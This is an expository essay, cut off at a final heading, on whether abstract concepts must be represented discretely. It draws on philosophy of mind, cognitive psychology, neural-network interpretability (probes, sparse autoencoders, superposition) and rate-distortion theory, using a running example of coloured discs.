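# Abstract categories and discrete representations: whether a concept can be continuous

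## The question and the terms it needs

Abstraction means treating different things as the same. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes it as setting aside some features of a thing and emphasizing others. For example, a person or machine that classes a red circle with other red things sets aside its shape. The resulting concepts often have names, which are separate words, sometimes arranged in levels such as animal, dog and poodle. Because the names are separate, abstract thinking can seem to need discrete representations, meaning internal states with nothing in between. The question is whether an abstract concept can instead vary by degree.

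Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over versions of this question. It is now a practical question for researchers who study the insides of neural networks, because their main tools return lists of separate items, and it matters whether the network really contains such a list.

### Coloured discs

Suppose a screen shows one coloured disc at a time. Four continuous variables describe each disc completely: its horizontal position, vertical position, diameter, and hue, which is an angle on the colour wheel.

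A system that keeps only each disc's diameter gives the same output for a 3 cm disc in the top left corner and one in the bottom right. The system therefore abstracts, meaning that it applies a mapping that treats inputs as the same although they differ in some respects. Its output can still be 3 cm, 3.1 cm or anything between. Dropping a variable in this way ignores one respect in which the inputs vary and keeps another at full resolution.

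A different system reports "red" whenever the hue lies within, say, 15 degrees of pure red, and "not red" otherwise. It ignores position and diameter too, but it also groups values of hue, treating every hue in a 30-degree range as the same. The result is a category, a set of things that the system treats alike.

Clark, Lerchner and colleagues worked out both operations mathematically in *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021). They treat an instance as a point in a space with real-valued dimensions. Deleting dimensions gives what they call a point concept, which still has an exact real number as its value on every remaining dimension. They found this too strict to be useful. If two instances have the values 3.15 and 3.16 on a colour dimension and agree on nothing else, they formally have nothing in common, because 3.15 is not 3.16. The paper therefore groups values into sets.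 RED becomes a set of numbers on the colour dimension, in effect "this shade, or that one, or that one", and DARKRED is a smaller set inside it.

The difficulty is real, but making colour discrete is not the only remedy. A measure of distance along the colour dimension would also show that 3.15 and 3.16 are close, while leaving colour continuous.

Dropping a variable is the same as grouping all of its values together. If every hue goes into a single group, for example, hue stops affecting the output. Clark and colleagues note that "any colour" and "colour unspecified" apply to exactly the same instances. The two operations differ in what remains afterwards. A system can discard position entirely and be left with a continuum of diameters, so the definition of abstraction alone does not make the result discrete.

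In everyday use, "abstract" can also mean having no material referent. *A Taxonomic Analysis of Abstraction*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, distinguishes this sense from abstraction over the attributes of a stimulus and abstraction over the instances of a category. Diameter and red are abstract in the attribute sense, and red is also abstract in the category sense. Democracy is abstract in the everyday sense, which is a separate difficulty.

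### Three questions in one

"Are concepts discrete?" runs together three questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

A single concept is continuous if it can take any value in a range, as diameter can. Red, with the 15-degree cut-off, takes only two values. But someone could also treat red as a matter of degree, so that a disc 5 degrees from pure red is a better red than a disc 14 degrees away. The category itself then has a continuum of values.

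The inventory of concepts is the set of concepts that a mind or model has. A system that tracks only diameter and hue has an inventory of two, although each varies continuously. Similarly, people have distinct concepts of temperature and weight, although temperatures form a continuum. So evidence that a mind has a countable set of concepts is no evidence that any of those concepts takes separate values.

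In the opposite mixture, the possible concepts form a continuum, but each one is strictly yes-or-no. The cut-off for red, for example, could be 15 degrees, 15.1, or any other value. An actual mind presumably uses only a few of these concepts, but they are hard to count if the cut-off changes with the occasion, as it does for some words. Lupyan points out that the meaning of "tall" depends on the comparison, so a short basketball player is short only next to other players.

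The remaining question is whether the discreteness is in the internal code or in the read-out, the step that turns an internal representation into a decision. A machine could hold the hue of a disc as a voltage and switch on a lamp when the voltage passes a threshold. An observer who sees only the lamp sees two states, but the internal code is continuous and all the discreteness is in the read-out. Much human behaviour involves a similar read-out. A driver has to decide whether the sign ahead is a stop sign, and a speaker who names a thing has to choose a word. Other uses of a category don't require such a decision. Lupyan notes that a person who is unsure whether a fruit is an apple can still judge it similar enough to one to be edible. An experiment that makes people choose between two words is therefore weak evidence about the internal code.

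Discrete parts can also produce a smooth-looking result. If a hundred on-off switches each have a different threshold along the range of hues, the number that are on can take 101 values, which is close to continuous for most purposes. Every number in a digital computer has finite precision, so all neural networks could be called discrete in a strict sense. It is more useful to call a representation discrete when its states are separate at the scale that matters for the concept, such as the difference between one shade and the next.

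### Definitions, prototypes and remembered examples

Psychologists and philosophers have three standard accounts of what a concept is, and each has consequences for boundaries.

On the classical theory, a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. A bachelor, for example, is anyone who is human, unmarried and male. An item either meets the conditions or does not, so the boundary is sharp and all members are equally good examples. Wittgenstein objected that ordinary concepts such as game have no such list. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, adds the problem of typicality effects. People are slower and less reliable at classifying an eel as a fish than at classifying a trout as one, and the classical theory cannot account for the difference.

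Prototype theory replaces the definition with a summary of the typical member, called the prototype. On this theory, an item belongs to the category to the extent that it resembles the prototype, so the category has no natural boundary. In the best-known experiment supporting the theory, Posner and Keele (1968) taught people to classify dot patterns that were random distortions of prototypes they had not seen during training. When tested, participants classified the prototypes more accurately than new distortions, and only slightly less accurately than the distortions they had studied.

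Exemplar theory holds that people store particular instances instead of a summary, and compare new items with those instances. In its favour, Lupyan reports that people tend to classify and recognize items they have seen before more accurately than the prototype. Membership is again graded. The region a category covers can have an irregular shape, because it depends on which examples the person has met, and it can shift as they meet more.

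These theories do not correspond neatly to continuous and discrete codes. Both similarity theories use graded representations, but they still give a sharp answer when the read-out rule is to choose the nearest prototype or the closest examples. A disc slightly nearer to the red prototype than to the orange one, for instance, is classified as red. Nor do graded judgements show that a concept lacks a definition. Triangles have a clear definition, yet Lupyan found that people rate a triangle with three unequal sides as less typical than an equilateral one, and are more inclined to deny that it is a "real" triangle.

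### Features, probes and dictionaries

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. At each layer, the input becomes a list of numbers called activations. A list of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space, and most discussion of what networks represent is about the geometry of that space.

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, but the word is used loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to single neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit, which is a subnetwork that explains some behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature more carefully as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour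 related to it. They define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge". The word "distinct" makes the set of concepts discrete, but the values that each concept takes could still be discrete or continuous.

The simplest such structure is a linear direction. Suppose a network that has learned to describe the discs represents diameter this way. Then some fixed vector φ exists such that larger discs push the activations further along φ, and anyone who has φ can recover the diameter by projecting the activations onto it. With several such features, the activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum:

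h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) separates the vector φ, which is fixed for the layer, from the number α, which measures how much the pattern is present in a particular input. In the terms used above, the vectors make up the inventory and the numbers are the values, so even the simplest textbook picture of features combines a discrete list with continuous quantities.

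The meaning of α is less clear. It could be the diameter of the disc or the strength of the signal that the disc is red. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls features like diameter "value-coding" because they encode a coordinate along a direction, and suggests that they may conflict with strict mathematical linearity. The paper also notes that researchers have not agreed on how to state the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions.

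A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles. Networks seem to represent many more properties than that, and according to the superposition hypothesis, they do so by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues found that small artificial networks represented more extra features as the features became sparser. Under superposition, a single neuron helps encode several unrelated properties, so interpreting a network one neuron at a time works poorly. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts for other reasons.

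Researchers use two tools to look for directions. One is a linear probe, a simple model fitted to the activations to predict a property chosen in advance. To find red, a researcher shows the network many discs, labels each one red or not red, and fits a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a linear read-out can use. This does not show that the network uses the information. It also does not show that the network has a two-valued representation of red, because the researcher supplied the two labels, and the probe can succeed even if the network represents only continuous hue.

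A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. An encoder turns h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero; a decoder multiplies z by the dictionary D to rebuild h; and in the standard version training minimizes

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes using too much of the dictionary. Researchers then look at the inputs that switch an entry on and give it a label. Which entries are on is a discrete fact about an input, and how strongly each one is on is a continuous fact. In practice the labels tend to describe only the discrete part.

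### The appeal of a finite list, and Smith's doubts

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states the linear representation hypothesis in its simplest form, in which a hidden state encodes a set of concepts C₁ to Cₙ and the activation vector is the sum of one vector for each concept. If every feature were a labelled direction and the list of directions were finite, anyone with the full list could translate any state of the model into the concepts it encodes. Some researchers hoped to make safety claims this way, by checking every feature for danger.

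Lewis Smith, who works on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, examined this hope in a 2024 essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He accepts as well supported the weak claim that networks represent some or many features as directions. The strong claim is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong claim with the assumption that each direction has one meaning that a human can understand in isolation. It implies that a large enough catalogue of features is a complete description of the model. Smith thinks the hypothesis is probably false.

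As part of his case, Smith asks whether dog is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and whether dog and greyhound should have separate entries in the catalogue. He also imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes independently. Six entries describe it properly, but an autoencoder with spare capacity might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. The problem is worse for the discs, because diameter and hue don't divide naturally into a set number of values, so a dictionary could keep adding entries for slightly larger, slightly more orange discs. At the limit, every data point gets its own entry. Smith compares this to Borges' character Funes, who gives each number its own name and cannot see that he has lost the number system by doing so.

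A system can also have knowledge that it doesn't explicitly represent. Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which knowledge consists in how the whole system is disposed to act. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a deep search favoured it, without any internal state that represents the reason. Even an exhaustive catalogue of features would omit this knowledge.

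Smith grants that few researchers may explicitly hold the strong hypothesis, but he objects that research plans rely on it. His arguments count against the claim that nothing has been left out, but they don't undermine the search for particular features, including worrying ones.

Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same sparse autoencoder on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the entries recur, and that a larger dictionary tends to split an entry of a smaller one into several. If the network held one true list, the runs should agree more. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer an explanation that fits the discs well. Concepts such as temperature, age and colour vary smoothly in the activations of the language model Llama 3.1-8B, and an autoencoder can cover such a continuum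 with separate entries that each respond to one stretch of it. Nothing makes two training runs divide the continuum in the same places. If this explanation is right, the disagreement between runs is evidence against a unique list of labels for temperatures, but the model could still have a single, stable concept of temperature.

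## Arguments that abstraction must end in discrete states

Several writers have argued, on quite different grounds, for something close to the claim that abstraction must end in discrete states. If that claim were true, a model could not have a single concept of temperature with continuous values.

### Dretske's speedometer

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that thinking begins when a mind converts analog information into digital form. *Sensation and Perception* (Dretske, 1981), an excerpt from his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, illustrates the conversion with a car. A speedometer registers any of 100 speeds, from 0 to 99 mph, and passes its reading to a device with four tones that tell a novice driver which gear to use. The device classifies speeds by discarding the differences within each range. The third tone, for example, sounds at every speed from 25 to 49 mph, so 32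 and 43 mph are treated as the same. If all speeds are equally likely, the pointer carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information about the speed, and the third tone carries log₂ (100/25) = 2 bits.

Dretske thinks all recognition requires discarding information. A child with sharp eyes may see a daffodil in more detail than her nearsighted teacher and still not know that it is a daffodil. She needs to learn to extract that one fact and discard the rest. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, adds that a computer that passed along everything it received could not recognize the letter A, because it would not respond to what different As have in common.

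This may not make thought discrete, because Dretske uses "digital" in what he calls a "slightly unorthodox way". On his definition, a signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no more specific information about s. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that fact digitally. A photograph carries it in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is.

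Dretske's definition of digital form does not mention separate states. A gauge that reports only a disc's diameter carries, in digital form, the information that the diameter is 3.1 cm, even if its reading can take any value. Dretske notes that the speedometer carries the exact speed digitally. The tones in his example are discrete because he chose a converter that groups speeds. His argument therefore supports the claim that cognition has to lose information, but information can be lost by dropping a variable as well as by grouping values.

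A defender could reply that the conversion produces a belief, and that people state beliefs in sentences, which are discrete. But a belief like "the diameter is 3.1 cm" is possible for every real number. People rarely have such exact beliefs about size, which could be due to the format of belief or just to the limited precision of eyes and memory.

### Harnad and the man who could not forget

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad reaches a similar conclusion in *To Cognize is to Categorize* (2005) by considering what an animal needs to do. He starts from Borges' character Funes, who remembers every instant of his life and can't understand why a dog should keep the same name from one moment to the next. An animal has to recognize things that recur, but no two moments are exactly alike, so it has to ignore most of the differences. Harnad thinks a true Funes could not speak. He could not name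 numbers either, because seeing that two groups have the same number of members requires abstraction.

This is a good argument that cognition needs abstraction, but the step to discreteness is weaker. Harnad says that a system categorizes when it gives the same output for the same kind of input. By this definition the diameter gauge categorizes, since it gives the same reading for every 3.1 cm disc, wherever the disc is. Cognition may well be categorization in this broad sense, but such categories can form a continuum. Harnad (2003), in *There is no Concrete*, writes that "To categorize, in other words, is to abstract". An argument for discreteness requires the converse, that to abstract is to sort into separate categories.

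Harnad writes that the output of categorization is "usually" discrete, and some of his own examples are exceptions. A boomerang appears to stay the same size as its image on the retina grows and shrinks. The visual system ignores the changes in the image and keeps a size, which can take any value. Harnad also describes a pigeon that has learned to peck one key for black and another for white. When it is shown intermediate greys without feedback, it pecks the black key more often the darker the grey is, and Harnad expects people to do the same.

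Funes is an odd example to use in support of discreteness, because he lost the number system by giving each number a separate name. If he could attend to a dog's size and ignore everything else about it, he would have an abstraction without needing any more names.

Harnad's better evidence comes from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 review of experiments on human judgement. People can detect very small differences in size between two things they see together or in quick succession. When they see one thing in isolation and have to identify it, they can reliably distinguish only about seven levels of a dimension such as size. Memory for size might therefore have about seven compartments, but a continuous memory with random errors would produce the same limit. If a remembered diameter could be wrong by up to half a centimetre, a person could reliably identify only about seven evenly spaced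 discs over a range of 7 cm, even though each memory could take any value. Limited capacity may still give a mind a reason to form categories, but that reason would be economy rather than the nature of abstraction.

Harnad also objects to graded membership. He argues that a bird is not to some degree a fish or a table, and that a person has to identify something as a bird before judging how typical a bird it is. The first point is convincing for birds and tables, but not for shades of grey, where Harnad calls the exact midpoint indeterminate. The second assumes that people identify things before they judge similarity, but prototype theory reverses that order.

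### Li's quotient

Xiu Li, an independent researcher, gives the most mathematical version of the argument in a preprint, *Visual Language Hypothesis* (2026). Li starts from the hypothesis that visual understanding needs a language in which many images correspond to a small number of discrete meanings. The example of the coloured discs is simple enough to illustrate each step of the argument.

Let X be the space of all possible images, and let G be a group of transformations that change an image without changing its meaning. Li calls these nuisances, and gives viewpoint and lighting as the main examples. For the discs, let G contain every shift of position, ignoring the edges of the screen. The orbit of an image is the set of images that the transformations in G can turn it into, so the orbit of a disc contains that disc at every position. The quotient X/G is the space that has one point for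 each orbit. An abstraction π must give the same output throughout an orbit:

π(g·x) = π(x) for every x in X and every g in G

Any such π can be written as π(x) = h(q(x)), where q maps each image to its orbit and h maps each orbit to a meaning.

Two discs lie in the same orbit if they have the same diameter and hue, so the quotient is a continuum of diameters combined with a circle of hues. If G also contains rotations of the colour wheel, only the diameters remain. If it contains magnifications as well, the quotient is a single point and all discs mean the same thing. The quotient is never a set of several separate categories. In general, if X is connected, so is X/G, because q is continuous and continuous maps send connected spaces to connected spaces.

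The finite set of meanings comes from a separate hypothesis, which Li assumes without deriving it. Under this hypothesis, knowledge can transfer between tasks only if the meanings form a finite set, built from primitives that Li compares to prime numbers. With a continuous set, meanings could drift and knowledge would be "domain-locked". Measurement seems to be a counterexample, because someone who learns to judge length on sticks can also judge the length of a rope, even though length is continuous.

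The preprint also gives two conflicting descriptions of X/G. One passage describes it as a small discrete set of classes, but another says it has loops, which a finite set of separate points cannot have. Networks are said to have difficulty representing these loops because they tend to simplify the shape of their data. The discs example has such a loop, since ignoring position and diameter leaves the circle of hues. The map h replaces that circle with red, yellow, green and blue only after the quotient is complete.

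According to Li, a network has to "expand and snap" to reach its meanings. It first stretches the data so that different meanings move apart, and then collapses each orbit into a single region. Li argues that smooth processing can't do the collapsing because a continuous map preserves the topology of its input, meaning its pieces, loops and holes. This is true of autoencoders, the case Li analyses most carefully. An autoencoder encodes its input and then rebuilds it, and it cannot create or destroy pieces or loops if its reconstructions are close enough to the originals and some technical conditions hold. But continuous maps in general don't preserve topology. For example, the map from a disc to its diameter is continuous, and it collapses every orbit to one value without any snap.

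Li's toy example has a similar gap. It uses images of sums such as "A + B", where A and B are whole numbers from 0 to n − 1 and the meaning is C = (A + B) mod n, the remainder after dividing the sum by n. A network could reconstruct such images perfectly without computing C, so Li concludes that learning meanings requires an outside signal, such as labels or captions. That may be right, but C is discrete only because A and B are. If the images showed two angles and the meaning was their sum modulo 360 degrees, the meaning would be continuous, but many pairs would still share one meaning and a network could still reconstruct the images without computing it. The need for an outside signal is therefore not evidence that meanings are discrete.

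### Where a snap is necessary

Any map that sorts a continuum of inputs into two or more separate categories must jump between categories somewhere. This follows from the theorem that a continuous map from a connected space to a discrete set is constant. A space is connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty open sets, and a set is open if, for each of its points, it also contains all points close enough to that point.

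Suppose f is a continuous map from the discs to the set {red, not red}, and that it maps at least one disc to red. Because f is continuous, a small enough change to a disc does not change the output, so the discs mapped to red form an open set, and so do the discs mapped to not red. These two sets don't overlap and together cover the whole space, which is connected, so one of them must be empty. The red set contains at least one disc, so f maps every disc to red.

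A network whose activations vary continuously with its input can therefore only approximate the category. For example, its score for red at a hue θ degrees away from pure red might be

s(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(θ − 15)))

where k sets the steepness. With k = 1, the score falls from 0.99 to 0.01 over about 9 degrees of hue. With k = 10, it does so in less than 1 degree. The width of the ramp is about 9.2/k, which is never zero. Two separate states appear only when something applies a threshold, such as "red if s is above 0.5", or an argmax, which picks the category with the highest score.

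Li says softmax, the function that sets the weights in a transformer's attention layers, creates "effective tears" in the representation. Softmax is a continuous function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For two options whose scores differ by 2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. For a difference of 10, the larger weight is 0.99995. As the difference shrinks to zero and changes sign, both weights pass smoothly through 0.5. Li limits the claim to large differences, where softmax comes close to a switch. Mixture-of-experts models, which Li also cites, are a better example because they typically send each input to only the few subnetworks with the highest scores, and that selection changes abruptly as the scores vary.

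The theorem also doesn't apply to inputs with gaps between them. If every disc is either pure red or pure green, a continuous function can output exactly 1 for the red discs and exactly 0 for the green ones, changing from 1 to 0 only across intermediate colors that no disc has. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which are already separate. Continuity alone therefore doesn't stop a language model from sorting texts into exact categories.

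An approximation can also be good enough to count as discrete. The voltages in a digital computer vary continuously, but people still describe them as zeros and ones. Maley (2018), in *Clarifying the Continuous and the Discrete*, argues that whether something is continuous or discrete is relative to a purpose or a level of description. Sand is a fluid to someone timing with an hourglass, but a collection of grains to an engineer trying to limit how many stick to a Mars rover. By this standard, a network has a discrete representation of red if its ramp is steep and few inputs fall on the ramp. Whether a network meets these conditions doesn't follow from the theorem, but researchers can find out by measuring activations across a range of hues.

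### Concepts with nothing close to them

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, studies natural abstractions, by which he means summaries of a system that carry the information relevant to many things far away from it. He expects the space of these abstractions to be approximately discrete, and his claim does not depend on how a network computes. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but no other natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to that concept.

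His main evidence is that people learn words from few examples. If the possible meanings of "snow" included endless slight variants, he argues, a listener would need an enormous number of examples to find the speaker's meaning. But a listener can get close to a meaning without finding it exactly. Suppose a speaker calls a disc red if its hue is within a certain number of degrees of pure red, and this cut-off could be any number. After seeing about 30 random discs with the speaker's labels, a listener can usually estimate the cut-off well enough to misclassify fewer than one new disc in ten. Ordinary conversation may not need more agreement than this.

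A commenter objected that concepts should vary continuously with a mind's values, training and senses, just as the best 100-colour palette for compressing a picture of a dog changes slightly with the measure of error, the algorithm, the dog and the camera angle. Wentworth replied by analogy that different clustering algorithms may draw slightly different boundaries around the same six clusters, and some may find three clusters or two, but they don't find a continuous series of clusterings from six clusters to one.

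The reply works if the data form clumps with gaps between them, as trees and other plants perhaps do, but not for evenly spread hues. If we divide the colour wheel into six equal groups and then rotate all six boundaries by one degree, the new grouping is exactly as good as the old one, and so is every grouping in between. The best groupings therefore form a continuum, and nothing in the data favours any one of them.

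Wentworth's claim is about which concepts there are, not the values each one takes. It is therefore compatible with a continuous concept such as temperature, and even helps explain how two people could share one.

### A sense of number

People may have a continuous concept of number, even though number is abstract and whole numbers are discrete. They can tell at a glance, without counting, which of two groups has more dots. Psychologists attribute this ability to an approximate number system, whose accuracy depends mainly on the ratio of the two numbers, so 10 against 20 is about as easy as 20 against 40. The ability is abstract in the sense used here, because people can make the same judgement about dots of different sizes and arrangements, and even about sequences of sounds.

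A common explanation of the ratio effect is that some quantity in the brain grows with the number of items, much as the mercury in a thermometer rises with temperature, and that comparisons become unreliable when two such quantities are close. This reverses Dretske's example of the car, where a continuous speed produced one of four tones, because a discrete variable in the world now has a continuous code in the brain. Beck (2018), in *Analog mental representation*, reviews such proposals and notes that philosophers and psychologists have argued for some type of analog representation for 50 years. The ratio effect alone doesn't prove that the code is continuous, since a code with many fine steps and some noise would produce it too.

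Another argument that thought must be discrete is that people combine concepts, as they combine words into sentences. The philosopher Sam Clarke argues that combining concepts is compatible with an analog format. In his view, the representations of the approximate number system are composed of parts, and so are other analog representations, such as those in early vision and visual imagery. Other philosophers dispute this.

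A follower of Dretske could answer that the number sense belongs to perception and that concepts begin later, with words such as "seven". This would preserve the claim that concepts are discrete, but partly by definition. The number sense already ignores the size and arrangement of the dots and guides a decision, so the follower would need a reason to exclude it other than its continuous format.

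### Chollet's two kinds of abstraction

Continuous codes seem less suited to procedures. In a 2020 talk that Palermo (2021) quotes in *Talk Review*, François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmark of visual puzzles, distinguished two kinds of abstraction. Both merge instances by eliminating some of their details. Value-centric abstraction measures the distance between instances in a continuous domain and merges similar ones into a prototype. Program-centric abstraction works over a discrete domain. It treats programs as graphs of operations, looks for parts with the same structure, and turns them into reusable functions.

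For example, a program that sorts numbers and one that sorts names can share every step except the comparison of two items. Someone who notices this can write a single sorting function for both. The distance between two programs is a poor guide to how differently they behave, because reversing one comparison makes a program sort backwards, and removing one step may stop it from working. Two working programs usually have no continuous series of working programs between them, so programs make a stronger case for discreteness than any argument about red.

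Chollet thinks intelligence combines both kinds of abstraction, so he does not claim that all abstraction ends in discrete states. But he thinks deep learning is suited only to the value-centric kind. In the *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a network as a chain of continuous geometric transformations, which he says makes it a poor fit for step-by-step logic such as carrying a digit in addition. In his example, a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes.

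Digits are separate inputs, so a continuous function can match any table of answers to them, and the connectedness theorem is not an obstacle in this example. Chollet's objection is that a network that interpolates between sums it has seen may not learn the rule that covers the others.

Later results have weakened his evidence from ARC. In 2020 the best entry in a public competition failed on 79.4% of the puzzles, and all the leading entries searched through discrete programs. Language models have since scored far higher on the first version of the benchmark, including OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. Systems built on deep networks can evidently learn to solve many problems of this kind. But such models typically write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Their scores therefore don't show whether continuous activations could solve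 the puzzles without being converted into discrete tokens at every step.

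## A coder with few bits

Information theory makes precise the idea that limited capacity gives a mind a reason to form categories. It models a coder that must describe its inputs as accurately as it can with a limited number of bits. For some kinds of input, the best code is a short list of separate signals, even though the inputs vary continuously.

### Rate and distortion

Suppose an encoder turns each input x into a signal, and a decoder turns the signal into a reconstruction y. The distortion d(x, y) measures how far the reconstruction is from the input, and here it will usually be the squared distance. The rate is the mutual information I(X;Y), the average number of bits the reconstruction carries about the input. If a coder always gives the same input the same signal and uses k signals equally often, the rate is log₂ k bits.

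Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Constrained BA Algorithm for Rate-Distortion and Distortion-Rate Functions*, give the standard definition of the rate-distortion function:

R(D) = min I(X;Y) subject to E[d(X,Y)] ≤ D

The minimum is over all ways of assigning reconstructions to inputs, including random assignments. R(D) is therefore the lowest rate at which an average distortion of D is possible.

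Suppose a coder reports the tosses of a fair coin, and distortion is the share of tosses that the decoder gets wrong. Reporting every toss correctly takes 1 bit per toss. Always guessing heads takes no bits and is wrong half the time. With half a bit per toss, the lowest possible error is 11%. Shannon (1959) showed that codes can get arbitrarily close to such limits by encoding long enough blocks of inputs together. A coder that handles one input at a time generally does worse.

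### Four clusters

The philosopher Manolo Martínez applied this theory to concepts in *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization* (2024). The paper describes a toy world in which each thing has two continuous features, such as length and weight. The things form four equally common round clusters centred at (7, 13), (14, 10), (9, 3) and (14, 3). Within a cluster, each feature has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a variance of 1. The coder's task is a version of what the psychologist Eleanor Rosch called cognitive economy.

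With squared error, the best reconstruction for a group of things is their average. The expected error is the scatter within clusters, which adds 1 for each feature, or 2 in total, plus the error from giving different clusters the same signal. With only one signal, the decoder always outputs (11, 7.25), the average of the four centres. The average squared distance from the centres to that point is 28.7, so the expected error is 30.7.

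With two signals, the best grouping merges the two upper clusters and the two lower clusters. Merging two clusters whose centres are a distance d apart puts each centre d/2 from their midpoint. This adds d²/4 to the error for things in those clusters, or d²/8 averaged over the whole world. For the upper pair, d² = 7² + 3² = 58, which adds 7.25. For the lower pair, d² = 5² = 25, which adds 3.1. The total is 2 + 7.25 + 3.1, or about 12.4.

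| Signals | Best grouping | Rate (bits) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four clusters together | 0 | 30.7 |
| 2 | Upper pair; lower pair | 1 | 12.4 |
| 3 | Upper left; upper right; lower pair | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 4 | Each cluster separately | 2 | 2.0 |

These figures ignore the few things nearer to another cluster's centre than to their own. Martínez used 4,000 sampled points and reports 30.6 for one signal and about 1.93 for four.

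Two bits therefore remove about 94% of the error. Removing all of it would take about 12 bits, enough to describe each of the 4,000 sampled points exactly.

Each new signal in the table splits an existing group, so the groupings form a small taxonomy with general categories at the top. Nobody put this hierarchy in by hand, but it depends on where the clusters are. If things were spread evenly along a line, the best two groups would be the halves and the best three would be the thirds. Those groupings don't nest, because the middle third straddles the boundary between the halves.

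The general categories here also have strange prototypes. The average of the upper pair is (10.5, 11.5), nearly four standard deviations from the centre of either cluster, so almost nothing in this world resembles it.

### Atoms and prototypes

Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor have argued that concepts are atoms, meaning symbols with no internal structure. Many psychologists think of a concept as a body of information, such as a prototype. Martínez argues that an efficient coder uses both. At 2 bits, the encoder compares each thing with four prototypes and sends the label of the nearest one. The label is an atom because its form doesn't describe the cluster. The decoder then replaces the label with the prototype. The trade-off between rate and distortion produced both atoms and prototypes, although the set-up assumed neither.

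This is a convincing account of how the two can work together, but it gives the label a rather small role. Martínez suggests that distance from the prototype can explain why some members of a category seem more typical than others. The encoder can measure that distance, but the label doesn't include it, so a process that receives only the label cannot tell a typical member from an odd one. People can judge typicality, so they must have access to more than an atomic label.

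Martínez gets a similar result for things with nine yes-or-no features, such as having wings. Each feature matches a hidden cause 95% of the time. A one-bit signal that selects between two prototypes, one with every feature and one with none, reduces the share of wrongly reconstructed features from 50% to 5%. The signal also correlates better with the hidden cause than with any visible feature, although the encoder has no access to the cause. These features are discrete from the start, however, so the example doesn't show that compression can break up a continuum.

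The same approach may explain some evidence that psychologists have used to argue for exemplar theory. In a 1998 experiment by Smith and Minda, people learned two categories of items with six binary features. Each category had one odd member that looked as if it belonged to the other. Learners misclassified the odd members at first and got them right later, which could mean that they switched from prototypes to remembered examples. Martínez reproduces the pattern with one coder whose rate gradually rises. At about 1 bit, the coder can convey only the gist of an item, which is wrong for the odd members. With more bits, it can treat them separately. This explanation assumes that learning raises the rate, which is plausible, but the experiment did not measure it.

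### More signals at the same rate

A coder with a rate of 2 bits can use more than four signals, even a continuum, if it chooses among them partly at random, so that each signal carries less information about the input. For example, the signal could be the position of a trembling pointer that can stop anywhere on a dial. Martínez finds that four signals are enough, although it seems plausible that more would help.

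Bits used to describe a thing's position within its cluster can't also be used to identify the cluster. Within a round cluster, r extra bits can reduce the error from 2 to 2 × 2⁻ʳ at best, so even the first small fraction of a bit reduces the error at a rate of only about 1.4 per bit. The coder could free half a bit by merging the two lower clusters, but that would add 3.1 to the error.

A general inequality called the Shannon lower bound shows how little a continuum could gain. For squared error summed over two features, it is

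R(D) ≥ h(X) − log₂(πeD)

where h(X), the differential entropy, measures how spread out the inputs are. In this world, the bound implies that no code with a rate of 2 bits can have an error below about 1.98, however many signals it uses. Four signals achieve about 1.99. The small gap exists because the lower clusters overlap slightly, so Martínez's claim that four signals are optimal at 2 bits is very nearly exact.

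With a higher rate, the best code stops being discrete. It doesn't add a fifth signal and then a sixth, because a round cluster has no natural place to split. Using two signals to divide a cluster into left and right halves would be no better than dividing it at any other angle.

Merhav (2010), in *Information Theory and Statistical Physics*, a set of lecture notes, explains what happens instead. Each thing in such a world is a cluster centre C plus Gaussian noise Z. Noise with a variance of 1 is equivalent to the sum of two independent pieces, Z₁ with variance 1 − v and Z₂ with variance v:

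X = C + Z₁ + Z₂

The best code at an error of v per feature has reconstructions distributed like C + Z₁ and loses Z₂. When v is 1, Z₁ vanishes and only the four centres remain, but if v is even slightly smaller, Z₁ can take any value and the reconstructions form a continuum. A coder that has to save bits therefore uses only four categories until it has enough bits to describe differences within them, and it describes those differences by degree.

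### When the best code is discrete

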